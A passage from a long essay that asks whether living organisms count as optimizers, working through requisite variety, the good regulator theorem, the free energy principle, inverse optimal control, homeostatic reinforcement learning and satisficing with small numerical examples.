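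Nakamura, Fukuoka and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System*, studied the other end of the pathway, where the signal reaches the motors that turn the bacterium's tails. They recorded two motors on the same cell. Since both receive the same internal signal, how closely their switching matches shows how much information gets through. In three normal cells, the lower bound on this information at any moment was 0.1 to 0.4 bits, and the upper bound was 0.5 to 0.8 bits. In mutants with a damaged signalling pathway, the information was below 0.2 bits. The researchers estimate that the senses supply no more than 0.04 bits in weak gradients, so the motors are not the limiting step in those conditions.

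But more information does not always mean better steering. A bacterium's movements affect what it senses next, so information flows from movement to sensing as well as from sensing to movement. In *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, Das and ten Wolde (2026) show mathematically that in shallow gradients these two flows, measured relative to the timescales of sensing and movement, fully determine how well a cell navigates. Their formula matched simulations of *E. coli* without any fitting. A cell that responds too strongly still navigates badly, even though both flows are large. Near a peak in concentration, it overshoots after each climb, like Frank's driver turning the wheel too hard.

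### Acting before the error

A feedback loop responds only after a variable has moved away from its target. In 1988, Sterling and Eyer introduced the term "allostasis" for regulation that anticipates what the body will need and shifts its targets accordingly. *Stratodynamics* gives several examples. The hormone cortisol rises before a person wakes, blood pressure rises before exertion, and the body can start releasing insulin at the sight or smell of food, before any sugar from the meal reaches the blood. Fever also shifts a target, so a feverish person shivers at a body temperature that would normally make them sweat.

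Anticipating a stressor can reduce an animal's response to it. *When prediction fails* describes an experiment in which European sea bass saw a cue one minute before a stressful event. The warning reduced their behavioural reaction and their cortisol release.

Sterling later argued that allostasis should replace homeostasis, because the body doesn't keep its variables constant or wait for errors before responding. Critics replied that Bernard and Cannon had never claimed strict constancy, and doubted that the new word added anything. According to *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*, hardly anyone denies that brains anticipate, and researchers increasingly distinguish "reactive" from "predictive" homeostasis. The choice of word doesn't affect whether organisms are optimizers, but anticipation might, because it seems to require some knowledge of the world.

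In control theory, anticipation of this kind is called feedforward, the open loop in Frank's example. It works only as well as the knowledge behind it. If insulin rises for a meal that never comes, blood sugar will fall and feedback will have to correct it. But feedforward can work with very little knowledge. *Bridging physiology and psychology* gives daily rhythms as one of the clearest examples of anticipation, and a body clock that raises cortisol before dawn only needs to track the time. The blind toy animal, which eats on odd steps and warms itself on even ones, anticipates its needs in the same way.

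### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described survival much as premise 1 does, as keeping essential variables within limits despite disturbances.

His law of requisite variety limits how well any regulator can do this. Variety is the number of different possibilities, or the logarithm of that number if we measure it in bits. A regulator can remove only as much variety from the outcomes as it has in its responses:

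*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

with each *V* in bits. The law assumes that if the response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

Suppose a mammal at 37 °C faces six kinds of weather, which would change its temperature by −2 to +3 degrees. It can shiver to warm itself by 2 degrees, sweat to cool itself by 2 degrees, or do nothing. The table gives its final temperature in each case.

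| Effect of the weather | Shiver | Do nothing | Sweat |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | **37** | 35 | 33 |
| −1 | **38** | 36 | 34 |
| 0 | 39 | **37** | 35 |
| +1 | 40 | **38** | 36 |
| +2 | 41 | 39 | **37** |
| +3 | 42 | 40 | **38** |

With the responses in bold, the animal always ends up at 37 or 38 °C. It can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than two, because with six kinds of weather and only three responses, it must use at least one response for two or more kinds of weather, which lead to different temperatures under the same response. In bits, the weather has a variety of log₂ 6, or 2.58, and the responses have log₂ 3, or 1.58, which leaves 1 bit in the outcomes.

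The law limits how few outcomes a regulator can achieve, but a regulator may not be able to reach that limit. An animal that couldn't sweat would have two responses, so the law would allow as few as three outcomes. In this table, though, the fewest it could achieve is four, from 37 to 40 °C. A bacterium also has two options at any moment, to keep running or to tumble, so each decision can remove at most one bit.

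Requisite variety compares regulation with disturbances, whereas Yudkowsky's optimization power compares an outcome with the results of acting at random. If the mammal chose its responses at random, it would have a one in three chance of ending up at 37 or 38 °C, whatever the weather. Reaching either temperature therefore counts as 1.58 bits of optimization power, which happens to equal the variety the animal removes from the outcomes.

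The two figures can differ if we change the example. As with the toy animal, adding useless actions raises the optimization score. Three extra responses that would each cool the mammal by ten degrees or more would raise its score to 2.58 bits without changing the variety removed. If the weather always has an effect of −2, an animal that always shivers stays at 37 °C and still scores 1.58 bits against random action, but there is no variety to remove. The blind toy animal also has no variety to remove when nothing disturbs it, so none of its 21.7 bits come from regulation.

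Variety also doesn't measure whether the outcomes are good. A dead body in a room at constant temperature has very little variety, so a regulator needs a target as well.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

If regulation required an internal model, homeostasis would bring organisms closer to meeting the stricter definitions of an optimizer, which require representations inside the system. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System."

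The theorem itself is narrower. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates it, an optimal regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning they have the lowest entropy. Any optimal regulator that is also as simple as possible must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a simplified copy that keeps some of the original's structure.

The mammal in the table sorts six kinds of weather into three groups, cold, mild and hot, and has one response for each group. Its responses are a simplified version of the weather, which is enough to make the animal a "model" of the weather in this sense. The animal doesn't need to predict or imagine anything, or know why it is cold.

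Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof doesn't justify the word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title, because it excludes needlessly complicated regulators. Suppose that burning brown fat warmed the mammal by exactly as much as shivering. An animal that switched between the two at random would regulate its temperature just as well, but it wouldn't always respond to the same weather in the same way, so its responses wouldn't be a simplified copy of the weather. The original theorem also assumes that the regulator has complete information about the system's state, which no animal has. Researchers in artificial life have also built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

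Virgo and his co-authors prove a different theorem that does cover every good regulator. They describe an agent with an internal state that determines its next action and changes with what it senses. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of the agent and its environment, such as all those in which body temperature is in range. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset *R* that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

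The observer can then read beliefs into the agent. When the agent is in state *x*, the observer treats it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that can occur together with *x* in *R*:

*ψ*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}

The theorem shows that an agent is a good regulator exactly when these beliefs change consistently with what it senses and does, and always imply that its goal is met. The beliefs can be less precise than the evidence allows, because the agent may forget things.

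The toy animal with no senses passes. When it is about to eat, its energy and warmth are both 2. When it is about to warm itself, its energy is 3 and its warmth is 1. Those two combinations make up *R*, so an observer can say that the animal believes its energy is 2 before a meal and 3 after one. If something swaps the two variables, the belief becomes false and the animal dies. In a world with such swaps, the animal is no longer a good regulator, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

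A doorstop also has a model under this theorem. It holds the door open by being there, and its model consists of one unchanging belief, that the door is in one of the acceptable states. Virgo and his co-authors call this model trivial. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme, and they expect many systems to fall in between. *E. coli* clearly does, because its methyl groups change with the food it meets and affect when it tumbles. The body's temperature loop does too. But the theorem doesn't include a measure of how trivial a model is, and separating organisms from doorstops would require one.

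The observer's role in the theorem is also a problem for anyone looking for an optimizer inside the organism. The observer decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and which set *R* to use, and different choices give different beliefs. Virgo and his co-authors insist that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, but they say the observer attributes the model to it. Hubinger and his co-authors require an optimizer to represent an objective itself and to search among alternatives. The theorem establishes neither, since a system can have beliefs that fit its goal without ever considering an alternative action.

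The theorem is an idealization when applied to living things. It covers deterministic systems that change in steps, and extending it to random systems isn't straightforward. It also requires the agent to stay within the good set forever, but every organism eventually dies.

### Friston's free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes the much broader claim, known as the free energy principle, that whatever persists acts as if it were minimizing surprise. Here, the surprise of a state is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the long-run probability of finding the system in that state. A fish is usually in water, so a fish on dry land is in a very surprising state. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low.

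*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) summarizes the argument's two steps. First, a system that lasts must keep returning to its usual states, which amounts to moving from higher surprise towards lower. Second, the system is separated from its surroundings by a "Markov blanket", a layer of states through which the inside and the outside influence each other. An animal's senses and muscles would be part of its blanket. The inside states then carry information about the outside, and an observer can interpret them as beliefs. Virgo and his co-authors say their theorem arose partly from trying to understand this argument with fewer assumptions.

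Surprise and optimization power are both negative logarithms of probabilities, but surprise uses the probability of a state given how the organism normally behaves, while optimization power uses the probability of an outcome under random action. The toy animal spends half its time with energy and warmth at 2 and the other half just after a meal, so each of these states has a surprise of only 1 bit, however unlikely the animal would be to survive by acting at random. A healthy organism likewise does things that are typical for it but would be very unlikely for a body acting at random.

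A common criticism is that the principle covers too much. The 2020 summary applies it to "anything that exists", provided it has a Markov blanket. A rock also spends nearly all its time in states that are usual for a rock. If the rock minimizes surprise too, any reason the principle gives for calling a tit an optimizer applies equally to the rock. The first step is also nearly true by definition, since a system's usual states are the ones it is usually in.

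Other critics think the principle covers too little. In 2021, Raja and colleagues argued that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. A candle flame, for example, constantly replaces its matter and has no stable boundary. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that essentially all systems with enough dimensions have a blanket, at least in a weaker sense that allows some leakage. This defends the principle against Raja's objection, but only by making it cover more things, which strengthens the criticism that it covers too much.

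There are technical doubts too. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) gave a counterexample to the original mathematical result and found that different papers had defined Markov blankets in non-equivalent ways. They did not conclude that the general idea was worthless. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) notes that X-rays can act on neurons without passing through the senses, which breaks the blanket condition even for a brain.

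*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which defends the approach, reports that the steady-state version of the principle is acknowledged to apply only to things that interact weakly or sparsely with their surroundings. To get round this limit, the paper proposes blankets that move and change. A tit takes in food and air and loses heat all day, so the steady-state version probably does not cover it.

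## Whether keeping within limits is the same as optimizing

A critic can accept this account of homeostasis and still deny that organisms optimize. In the critic's view, an optimizer always seeks more of something, such as money or speed, whereas a homeostat stops when conditions are good enough. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C does nothing at 20 °C. If the critic is right, premise 4 is too broad, because a regulator can reliably hit a small target without maximizing anything.

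Feedback is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimizing. Negative feedback, the error-correcting loop behind homeostasis, returns a system to a target, so it doesn't cover cases where more is always better, such as a trader who wants as much money as possible. Positive feedback, in which a change produces more of the same change, also occurs where nothing seems to be optimized. Snow reflects sunlight, so the ground cools and more snow falls, but few people would say that the planet is optimizing for snow. Some optimizing needs no loop of either kind. Someone who tries random settings on a machine and keeps the best one is optimizing, even though no attempt helps with the next.

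### Rewriting limits as costs

A better reply is that one can rewrite any limit as a penalty to minimize. Suppose we give an animal no penalty points while its temperature is between 36.4 and 37.5 °C, and one point for every hour outside that range. An animal that stays in the range gets zero points, the lowest possible score, so it is a perfect minimizer.

Keeping within a limit can correctly be described as minimizing a cost function, but the description adds very little. We built the cost function from the limit, so it predicts nothing that the limit didn't already predict. All temperatures within the range score equally, just as all the survivors did until we ranked them and found the toy animal's 10 unused bits.

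Penalizing the square of body temperature's distance from 37 °C implies that an animal at 36.5 °C would benefit from warming up a little, even though it is already within its limits. "Keeping within limits" can therefore mean staying anywhere in a range or staying as close as possible to a point, and only staying anywhere in a range means stopping at "good enough".

The rewriting also works on quantities that aren't regulated. Suppose a person eats the same amount every day, and a heavier body burns more. The person's weight will rise until the body burns as much as it takes in, then stay there. Biologists call this a settling point, because nothing in the body has to measure weight or defend a target. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) point out that one can still write an energy function that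 is lowest at the settling point, and they treat the two descriptions as equivalent.

A settling point and a set point are equivalent only while conditions stay the same. If a person starts eating 10% more, and their body burns energy in proportion to its weight, their weight will settle 10% higher. A person whose body defended a set point would burn more energy or feel less hungry until their weight came back down. An experimenter can therefore tell the two apart, even though the same objective function fits both before the change.

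### A regulator that wastes effort

A feedback rule cannot always be rewritten as minimizing a cost if we restrict the form of the cost. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether every feedback rule that stabilizes a system also minimizes some meaningful cost, and he found that the answer was no, at least for the costs he considered. Krstic (2024), in *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System*, credits him with inventing inverse optimal control, which starts with a controller and looks for a cost that it minimizes.

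The simplest example has one variable, *x*, which measures how far something has moved from its target. Left alone, *x* grows at a rate *a*, as the lean of a bird on a thin twig grows once it starts to tip. The bird applies a correction *u*, so

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*, with *u* = −*kx*

The gain *k* is how strongly the bird corrects for a given lean. Substituting the correction gives d*x*/d*t* = −(*k* − *a*)*x*, so any gain greater than *a* shrinks the lean to zero and keeps the bird on its twig.

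Now suppose that both leaning and correcting are costly, and that the total cost is the sum over time of *qx*² + *ru*², where *q* is zero or more and *r* is positive. For a starting lean of 1, the squared lean adds up to 1/(2(*k* − *a*)) and the squared effort to *k*²/(2(*k* − *a*)). The total cost is therefore

(*q* + *rk*²) / (2(*k* − *a*))

Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives *k*(*k* − 2*a*) = *q*/*r*. The right-hand side can't be negative, so the best gain is always at least 2*a*. Gains between *a* and 2*a* stabilize the bird but don't minimize any cost function of this form.

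With *a* = 1, the totals are as follows.

| Gain | Total squared lean | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 |

A gain of 1.5 works, but a gain of 2 leaves less lean and also takes less effort, because with a smaller correction the lean lasts longer and the bird has to correct it for longer. So 1.5 is never the best gain, however much the bird minds leaning compared with effort. The formula would give 1.5 only if *q*/*r* were −0.75, which would mean that leaning was a benefit.

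The critic is therefore right that a system can regulate without optimizing. A bird with a gain of 1.5 reliably returns to a small target from a range of starting points, so it meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system. But it does its job badly however we weigh the two costs.

The gap is narrower for variables that correct themselves, which have a negative *a*. For example, a warm body in cool air loses heat faster if it gets a little too hot, so some of the excess heat disappears without any regulation. When *a* is negative, 2*a* is too, and every gain of zero or more minimizes some cost of this form. The only stable rules that don't minimize such a cost push the variable slightly in the wrong direction. Kalman's result therefore matters most for tasks like balance, where a small error grows if the animal ignores it.

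### Another cost for the same behaviour

The bird's wasteful gain may still be optimal by some other standard. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, proved that every stabilizing linear controller minimizes some quadratic cost, if the cost can include a term that multiplies the deviation by the correction. This cost is positive-definite, so it is above zero unless the deviation and the correction are both zero. Their proof covers systems that change in steps, and they note that the result also holds in continuous time.

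For the bird with a gain of 1.5, one such cost is

(*u* + *x*)² + 0.25*x*²

This cost function is less contrived than it looks, because when *a* = 1, *u* + *x* is the speed at which the lean is changing. The function penalizes fast movement as well as leaning, so a bird that needed to straighten up smoothly would do best with a gain of 1.5. The same approach works for any gain *k* above *a*, if the cost function is the square of the speed plus (*k* − *a*)² times the square of the lean.

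The bird is therefore wasteful if effort matters and optimal if smoothness does, and we can't tell which matters by watching it. Zanon and Bemporad also proved that each stabilizing controller minimizes infinitely many objective functions. For instance, a gain of 3 minimizes 3*x*² + *u*², which penalizes lean and effort, and also minimizes the squared speed plus four times the squared lean.

Their alternative proof uses a cost proportional to (*u* + *kx*)², which penalizes the controller only for departing from its own rule. Every controller follows its own rule, so every controller has zero cost. This is true even of a faulty controller in an example they give, which makes the deviation grow by 10% per step when it would shrink by 10% per step if left alone. If every possible controller is perfect by some standard, calling one perfect doesn't distinguish it from any other.

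Positive-definite costs exclude the faulty controller because the cost keeps rising as the deviation grows. But a linear controller minimizes some positive-definite quadratic cost exactly when it stabilizes the system, so calling it an optimizer in this sense just means that it regulates.

To say more, a defender needs evidence of what the bird is supposed to be minimizing, and that evidence can't come from the behaviour the theory is meant to explain. A physiologist might measure how much energy the bird burns when correcting and how the risk of falling rises with the lean. The theory would then predict a particular gain, which the bird might not have. A defender could also infer what the bird minimizes from its behaviour under one set of conditions and test that under another. If each correction used twice as much energy, a bird with a gain of 3 that was minimizing lean and effort should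 lower its gain to about 2.6. If it was minimizing lean and speed, its gain should stay at 3.

### When seeking more means staying put

The critic also wrongly assumes that wanting more of something is incompatible with stopping. Keramati and Gutkin show that the two are compatible. They use reinforcement learning, the theory of how an animal or machine can learn to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time.

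They start from a quantity called drive, written *D*, which measures how far an animal's internal state is from its set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive:

*r*ₜ = *D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁

A meal is rewarding to a hungry animal because it brings the animal closer to its set point. If the animal is already there, eating takes it past that point and the reward is negative. An animal that always wants more reward will therefore stop eating when it reaches its set point.

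Keramati and Gutkin then assume that animals discount the future, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for only γᵗ of its value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The sum of discounted rewards is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Each *D* after the first appears twice. *D*₁, for example, appears once as −*D*₁ and once as +γ*D*₁, which together make −(1 − γ)*D*₁. If the path ends at the set point, where drive is zero, collecting the terms gives

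total reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The last bracket is the sum of discounted deviations. Since the starting drive *D*₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, the path with the most reward also has the least deviation.

If γ = 1, the bracket disappears and the total reward is *D*₀. Suppose an animal is two units from its set point and dies at four units. It can go straight back or get hungrier first.

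| Path | Drive at each step | Reward without discounting | Reward with γ = 0.9 | Discounted deviation with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| Detour | 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.44 | 5.61 |

Without discounting, the animal gets the same total reward from the detour as from the direct path, even though the detour takes it within one unit of death, because the reward for recovering exactly cancels the penalty for getting hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk over hills, where the climbs and descents add up to the difference in height between start and finish, whatever the route. They conclude that an animal has to discount future rewards to keep its body stable.

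That conclusion holds only for an animal that pursues reward as they define it. An animal that directly minimized its total deviation wouldn't need to discount, because the undiscounted total is 1 on the direct path and 6 on the detour. By the same formula, the difference in reward between a safe path and a dangerous one is small if γ is very close to 1.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward and reducing *D* are the same thing once we define reward as a reduction in *D*. The proof doesn't depend on what *D* measures. It would work equally well if *D* were the number of unread letters on a desk, or zero throughout a range and positive outside it. This equivalence answers the critic's general point, since the same creature can be a maximizer under one description and a homeostat under another. Whether animals find things rewarding because those things reduce a bodily deviation is a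 separate, empirical question.

Some evidence comes from an experiment, described by Keramati and Gutkin, in which researchers gave rats a daily injection of alcohol just after a distinctive signal. The alcohol significantly lowered the rats' body temperature on the first day, but this effect had gradually disappeared after eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up before the injection. A simulated animal that learned from drive reduction did the same, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, a 2021 follow-up, lists risk aversion and cocaine addiction among the other behaviours that researchers have modelled this way.

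The same flexibility makes some of the theory's explanations hard to test. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, *T*, to the reward for very tasty food. If drive is the square of the deviation from the set point and each portion provides *K* units of nutrition, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/2*K*, or as making the animal overestimate its deficit by that amount. With a bonus of 4 and portions of 2 units, the animal behaves as though its set point were one unit higher. An observer who saw only how much it ate couldn't tell whether it was regulating badly around the old set point or perfectly around a new one.

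### Testing for a target

Keramati and Gutkin propose an experiment that could distinguish an animal that aims for a set point from one that only stays above a minimum. For an hour, pressing a lever delivers a 1-gram portion. The portions then shrink to 0.125 grams without warning.

An animal that only keeps its reserves above a minimum presses whenever they fall below it. When the portions shrink, each one lasts an eighth as long, so the animal goes from one steady rate of pressing to a faster one. An animal that tries to stay close to its set point has learned how long to wait between large portions, and at first it waits just as long as before. It then receives much less than it expected and has to press several more times to get back to the set point. The theory therefore predicts a short burst of pressing, followed by a steady rate slower than the burst but faster than before the change.

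Both predictions come from simulations rather than tests on animals. An animal with a lower and an upper limit would keep pressing in bursts, each starting at one limit and stopping at the other, whereas an animal that aims for a set point would have only one burst. Seeing a single burst therefore wouldn't be enough to tell them apart, but seeing whether more bursts follow could be. Behaviour can thus show whether an animal aims for "good enough" or "as close as possible", even though a cost function fits either animal.

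### Simon's satisficers

In 1956 the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued for treating "good enough" as a category of its own. According to Hamidi and Deacon's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), he coined the verb "to satisfice" with biological adaptation explicitly in mind. Simon thought that real behaviour fell far short of the maximizing that economists assumed, and that organisms "adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize.'"

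A simple foraging calculation like Simon's shows why an organism might not need to optimize. An animal walks along branching paths. At each junction it can take any of *d* paths, and a fraction *p* of the junctions have food. The animal can see food up to *v* moves ahead, and it starves if it goes more than *H* moves without eating. When it sees food it goes there, and otherwise it wanders at random.

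Each move brings *d*ᵛ new junctions into view. The animal has to see food within *H* − *v* moves, because it needs the last *v* moves to reach it. The chance that it starves before its next meal is therefore

(1 − *p*)^((*H* − *v*)*d*ᵛ)

Suppose that one junction in 10,000 has food, that each junction offers ten paths, and that the animal can last 103 moves.

| Moves the animal can see ahead | Chance of starving before the next meal |
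|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 4 | Practically zero |

An animal that can see three moves ahead almost always finds its next meal, even though it never compares routes or works out the best direction. If it needs a thousand meals in its life, it has about a 96% chance of getting them all. Seeing a fourth move ahead would raise that chance to nearly 100%, but choosing more cleverly among meals could add at most 4 percentage points.

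This supports Simon's claim that simple choices can be enough, but it doesn't contradict the argument about weak optimizers. A blind animal that wanders at random has about a 1% chance of finding its next meal, so the sighted animal's success counts as 6.6 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The sighted animal is an optimizer under premise 4, while Simon would call it a satisficer. Both descriptions fit what the animal does, and the disagreement is over whether "optimizing" should include doing much better than chance or only doing the best one can.

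The result also depends on how much food there is. If food were ten times scarcer, the animal that sees three moves ahead would starve before its next meal about 37% of the time, and seeing one more move ahead would save its life. Satisficing therefore looks sensible when the limits are loose.

### Limits without a cost

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, which can be used to study survival without defining a quantity to minimize. It starts with a set of acceptable states and identifies those from which a system can stay within the set indefinitely. These states make up the viability kernel.

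The toy animal's energy and warmth can each be 1, 2 or 3 while it lives, which makes nine living states. It can survive forever from eight of them. If both variables are 2, for example, it can alternate between eating and warming itself. If both are 3, eating or warming itself would kill it, but singing lowers both to 2, and it can carry on from there. In the ninth state, both are 1 and every action is fatal, so that state is outside the kernel.

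To survive, the animal only has to choose actions that keep it inside the kernel. It doesn't need to rank those actions, and if several would work, the theory gives no reason to prefer one. This is an exact version of what the critic means by keeping within limits. Staying inside the kernel also requires the animal to act before a variable goes out of range, because by then it would already be dead.

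One could again assign a penalty of 0 inside the kernel and 1 outside it, but this would only relabel the kernel. A more serious problem for the critic is that real animals rarely have a perfectly safe option. In the earlier foraging example, a hungry tit risked death whatever it did, so if "viable" means certain to survive, the bird had no viable actions.

The obvious fix is to require a minimum probability of survival. The rule "forage boldly until full" gave the tit a 98.6% chance of surviving the day, and the best policy gave it 98.9%. Both meet a minimum of 98%, but only the best policy meets one of 98.8%. As the minimum rises, fewer policies count as good enough, until only the best is left.

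### Minimal criteria

Hamidi and Deacon make a related argument from research on computer programs that evolve solutions to problems. Many of these programs score each candidate and keep the best. Others use a minimal criterion, which lets any candidate that meets a basic requirement reproduce, whether it passes barely or easily. In living things, the criterion would be surviving long enough to reproduce. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this single test can produce animals that fly, see and hear well, even though nothing scored them on those abilities.

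Their argument is against the reward hypothesis, the idea in reinforcement learning that every goal can be expressed as maximizing a single number. The hypothesis holds only if preferences satisfy certain axioms, including that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equal. SensorimotorAI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light (Mani Hamidi)* describes a talk in which Hamidi developed this point. Grass and grasshoppers live side by side in different niches, and there is no fact about which is better. He argued that if evolution has goals at all, no single number can represent them.

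That seems right about grass and grasshoppers, but it doesn't show that an individual grasshopper has no ranking of its options. A grasshopper doesn't choose between living as grass and living as a grasshopper, but it does have to choose between feeding and hiding because it can't do both at once. Like the idea of natural drift, minimal criteria explain why life is so varied better than they explain what one animal does next.

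Hamidi doesn't apply the argument to bodily needs. According to SensorimotorAI, he said that drives such as hunger and thirst are instrumental goals, and that homeostatic models of reward describe them well as ordinary optimization that converges on a target. His objection was about where those drives come from.

David Abel, whose work on reinforcement learning Hamidi and Deacon were answering, asked Hamidi where the threshold comes from if organisms satisfice. Hamidi replied that the explanation has to come from evolution and should describe the particular mechanisms involved. Abel's question is difficult for anyone who wants to keep satisficing separate from optimizing. If a tit stops feeding at a certain weight because a heavier bird would be easier for hawks to catch, its threshold already reflects a comparison of risks. The Wytham tits' weights changed with the number of hawks, which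 fits this explanation whether or not any bird made the comparison.

Limited resources make staying within limits even harder to distinguish from optimizing. Hamidi and Deacon report that programs using minimal criteria found much better solutions once researchers made resources part of the criterion. This makes sense because, when resources are scarce, whether one candidate passes can depend on how much the others take, so a fixed test of being good enough becomes partly a test of being better than the others.

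### Several needs at once

Most of the examples so far involve one variable at a time, but an animal has to keep many variables within limits with only one body and limited time. SensorimotorAI quotes a 2019 paper by Juechems and Summerfield, who find it odd that most models of reward treat value as a single quantity when animals have to satisfy many constraints together, such as satiety, hydration and warmth.

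An animal with several needs has to rank them only if it lacks the time to meet them all. Suppose a bird needs five hours a day to feed and one and a half to preen. If it has eight hours of daylight, it can do both and doesn't have to decide which matters more. If it has only six, it must cut short its feeding, its preening or both. Whatever it does, it treats one shortfall as less bad than another. If it makes such choices consistently, an observer can describe them as a ranking, even if the bird has never mentally represented one.

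Keramati and Gutkin build the ranking into their definition of drive, which combines all the deviations into one number:

*D* = (|Δ₁|ⁿ + |Δ₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

Each Δ is the distance of one variable from its set point, and *n* > *m* > 1. Suppose *n* = 4 and *m* = 2. For an animal that is one unit thirsty and not hungry, drinking enough to remove its thirst reduces drive from 1 to 0, a reward of 1. If the animal is also two units hungry, the same drink reduces drive only from 4.12 to 4, a reward of 0.12. Eating enough to reduce its hunger by one unit would give a reward of 2.71. One strong need therefore makes satisfying another less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

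The formula needs a common scale to compare hunger with cold, though, and the set points don't determine how many grams of missing food are as bad as one degree of cooling. For an animal that needs to survive, the natural choice is how much each shortfall raises its risk of death. But then the animal's separate limits are no longer the whole standard, because they serve to increase a single quantity, the probability of survival.

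A defender of satisficing can reply that an animal needs no common scale if it follows a simple rule, such as attending to whichever need is greatest. The toy animal does this when it raises the lower of its two variables, and it survives indefinitely. But real animals, unlike the toy animal, usually lose time or energy when they switch between eating and warming themselves.

A hypothetical animal needs 60 minutes of eating and 60 of drinking, and its food and water are ten minutes' walk apart. If it does all its eating before walking over to drink, it finishes in 2 hours and 10 minutes. If it always turns to the greater need, it leaves for the water after a minute of eating, turns back after two minutes of drinking, and takes 12 hours in all, ten of them spent walking. On a long enough day, both schedules meet the animal's needs, so both are good enough. On a winter day with six hours of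 light, only the first schedule is. With two and a quarter hours of light, only the best schedule would be good enough, so satisficing and optimizing would require the same behaviour.

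## Whether the organism optimizes or selection did it beforehand

Natural selection could also explain premise 3, that organisms reliably stay viable. Tits whose behaviour was ill-suited to past winters died and left no descendants, so today's tits inherit behaviour that works. On this view, selection did the optimizing before the bird hatched, and the bird itself is not an optimizer.

The toy animal shows how this could happen. Suppose each newborn inherits a rule consisting of two actions, which it repeats for life. There are nine such rules, and only "eat, then warm" and "warm, then eat" keep the animal alive. If a population starts with all nine rules in equal numbers, the animals with the other seven die within two steps, and the next generation inherits only rules that work.

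Reducing nine possibilities to two takes log₂(9/2), or 2.17 bits, of selection. Each survivor then keeps applying the same rule, so it scores 21.7 bits for surviving 20 steps and 217 bits for surviving 200. A little selection can therefore account for a very high score, even though none of the animals chose anything.

### Adaptation-executers

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) is the best-known statement of this view. Its title phrase comes from Tooby and Cosmides's *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), which argues that an animal's behaviour results from its adaptations and what those adaptations respond to. Selection built the adaptations over many generations, but it can't adjust what one animal does in one situation. The adaptations often, but not always, produce behaviour that suits the circumstances.

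Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman, Susan, who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks people maximize fitness will ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism suited the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

Yudkowsky compares an adaptation to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't change shape when someone tries it on a flat-head screw. The purpose of turning screws was in the designer's mind, not in the screwdriver. Human taste buds similarly reflect a long history in which people who liked sugar and fat had more children, and they haven't changed now that chocolate is cheap. A LessWrong entry, *adaptation executors*, suggests that if taste buds were optimizing for fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might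 begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

In their slogan, Tooby and Cosmides contrast executing adaptations with maximizing fitness, not with optimizing in general. They accept that some evolved mechanisms probably pursue goals, such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant", but deny that any of them has fitness as its goal. They suspect that no computational system could have that goal. One reason may be that an animal can't sense how many grandchildren a decision will bring in the way it can sense that it is cold.

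An animal could therefore execute an adaptation by optimizing its temperature. That would be enough for the numbered argument, which is about staying viable and doesn't require organisms to maximize the number of their descendants.

### When an inherited response misfires

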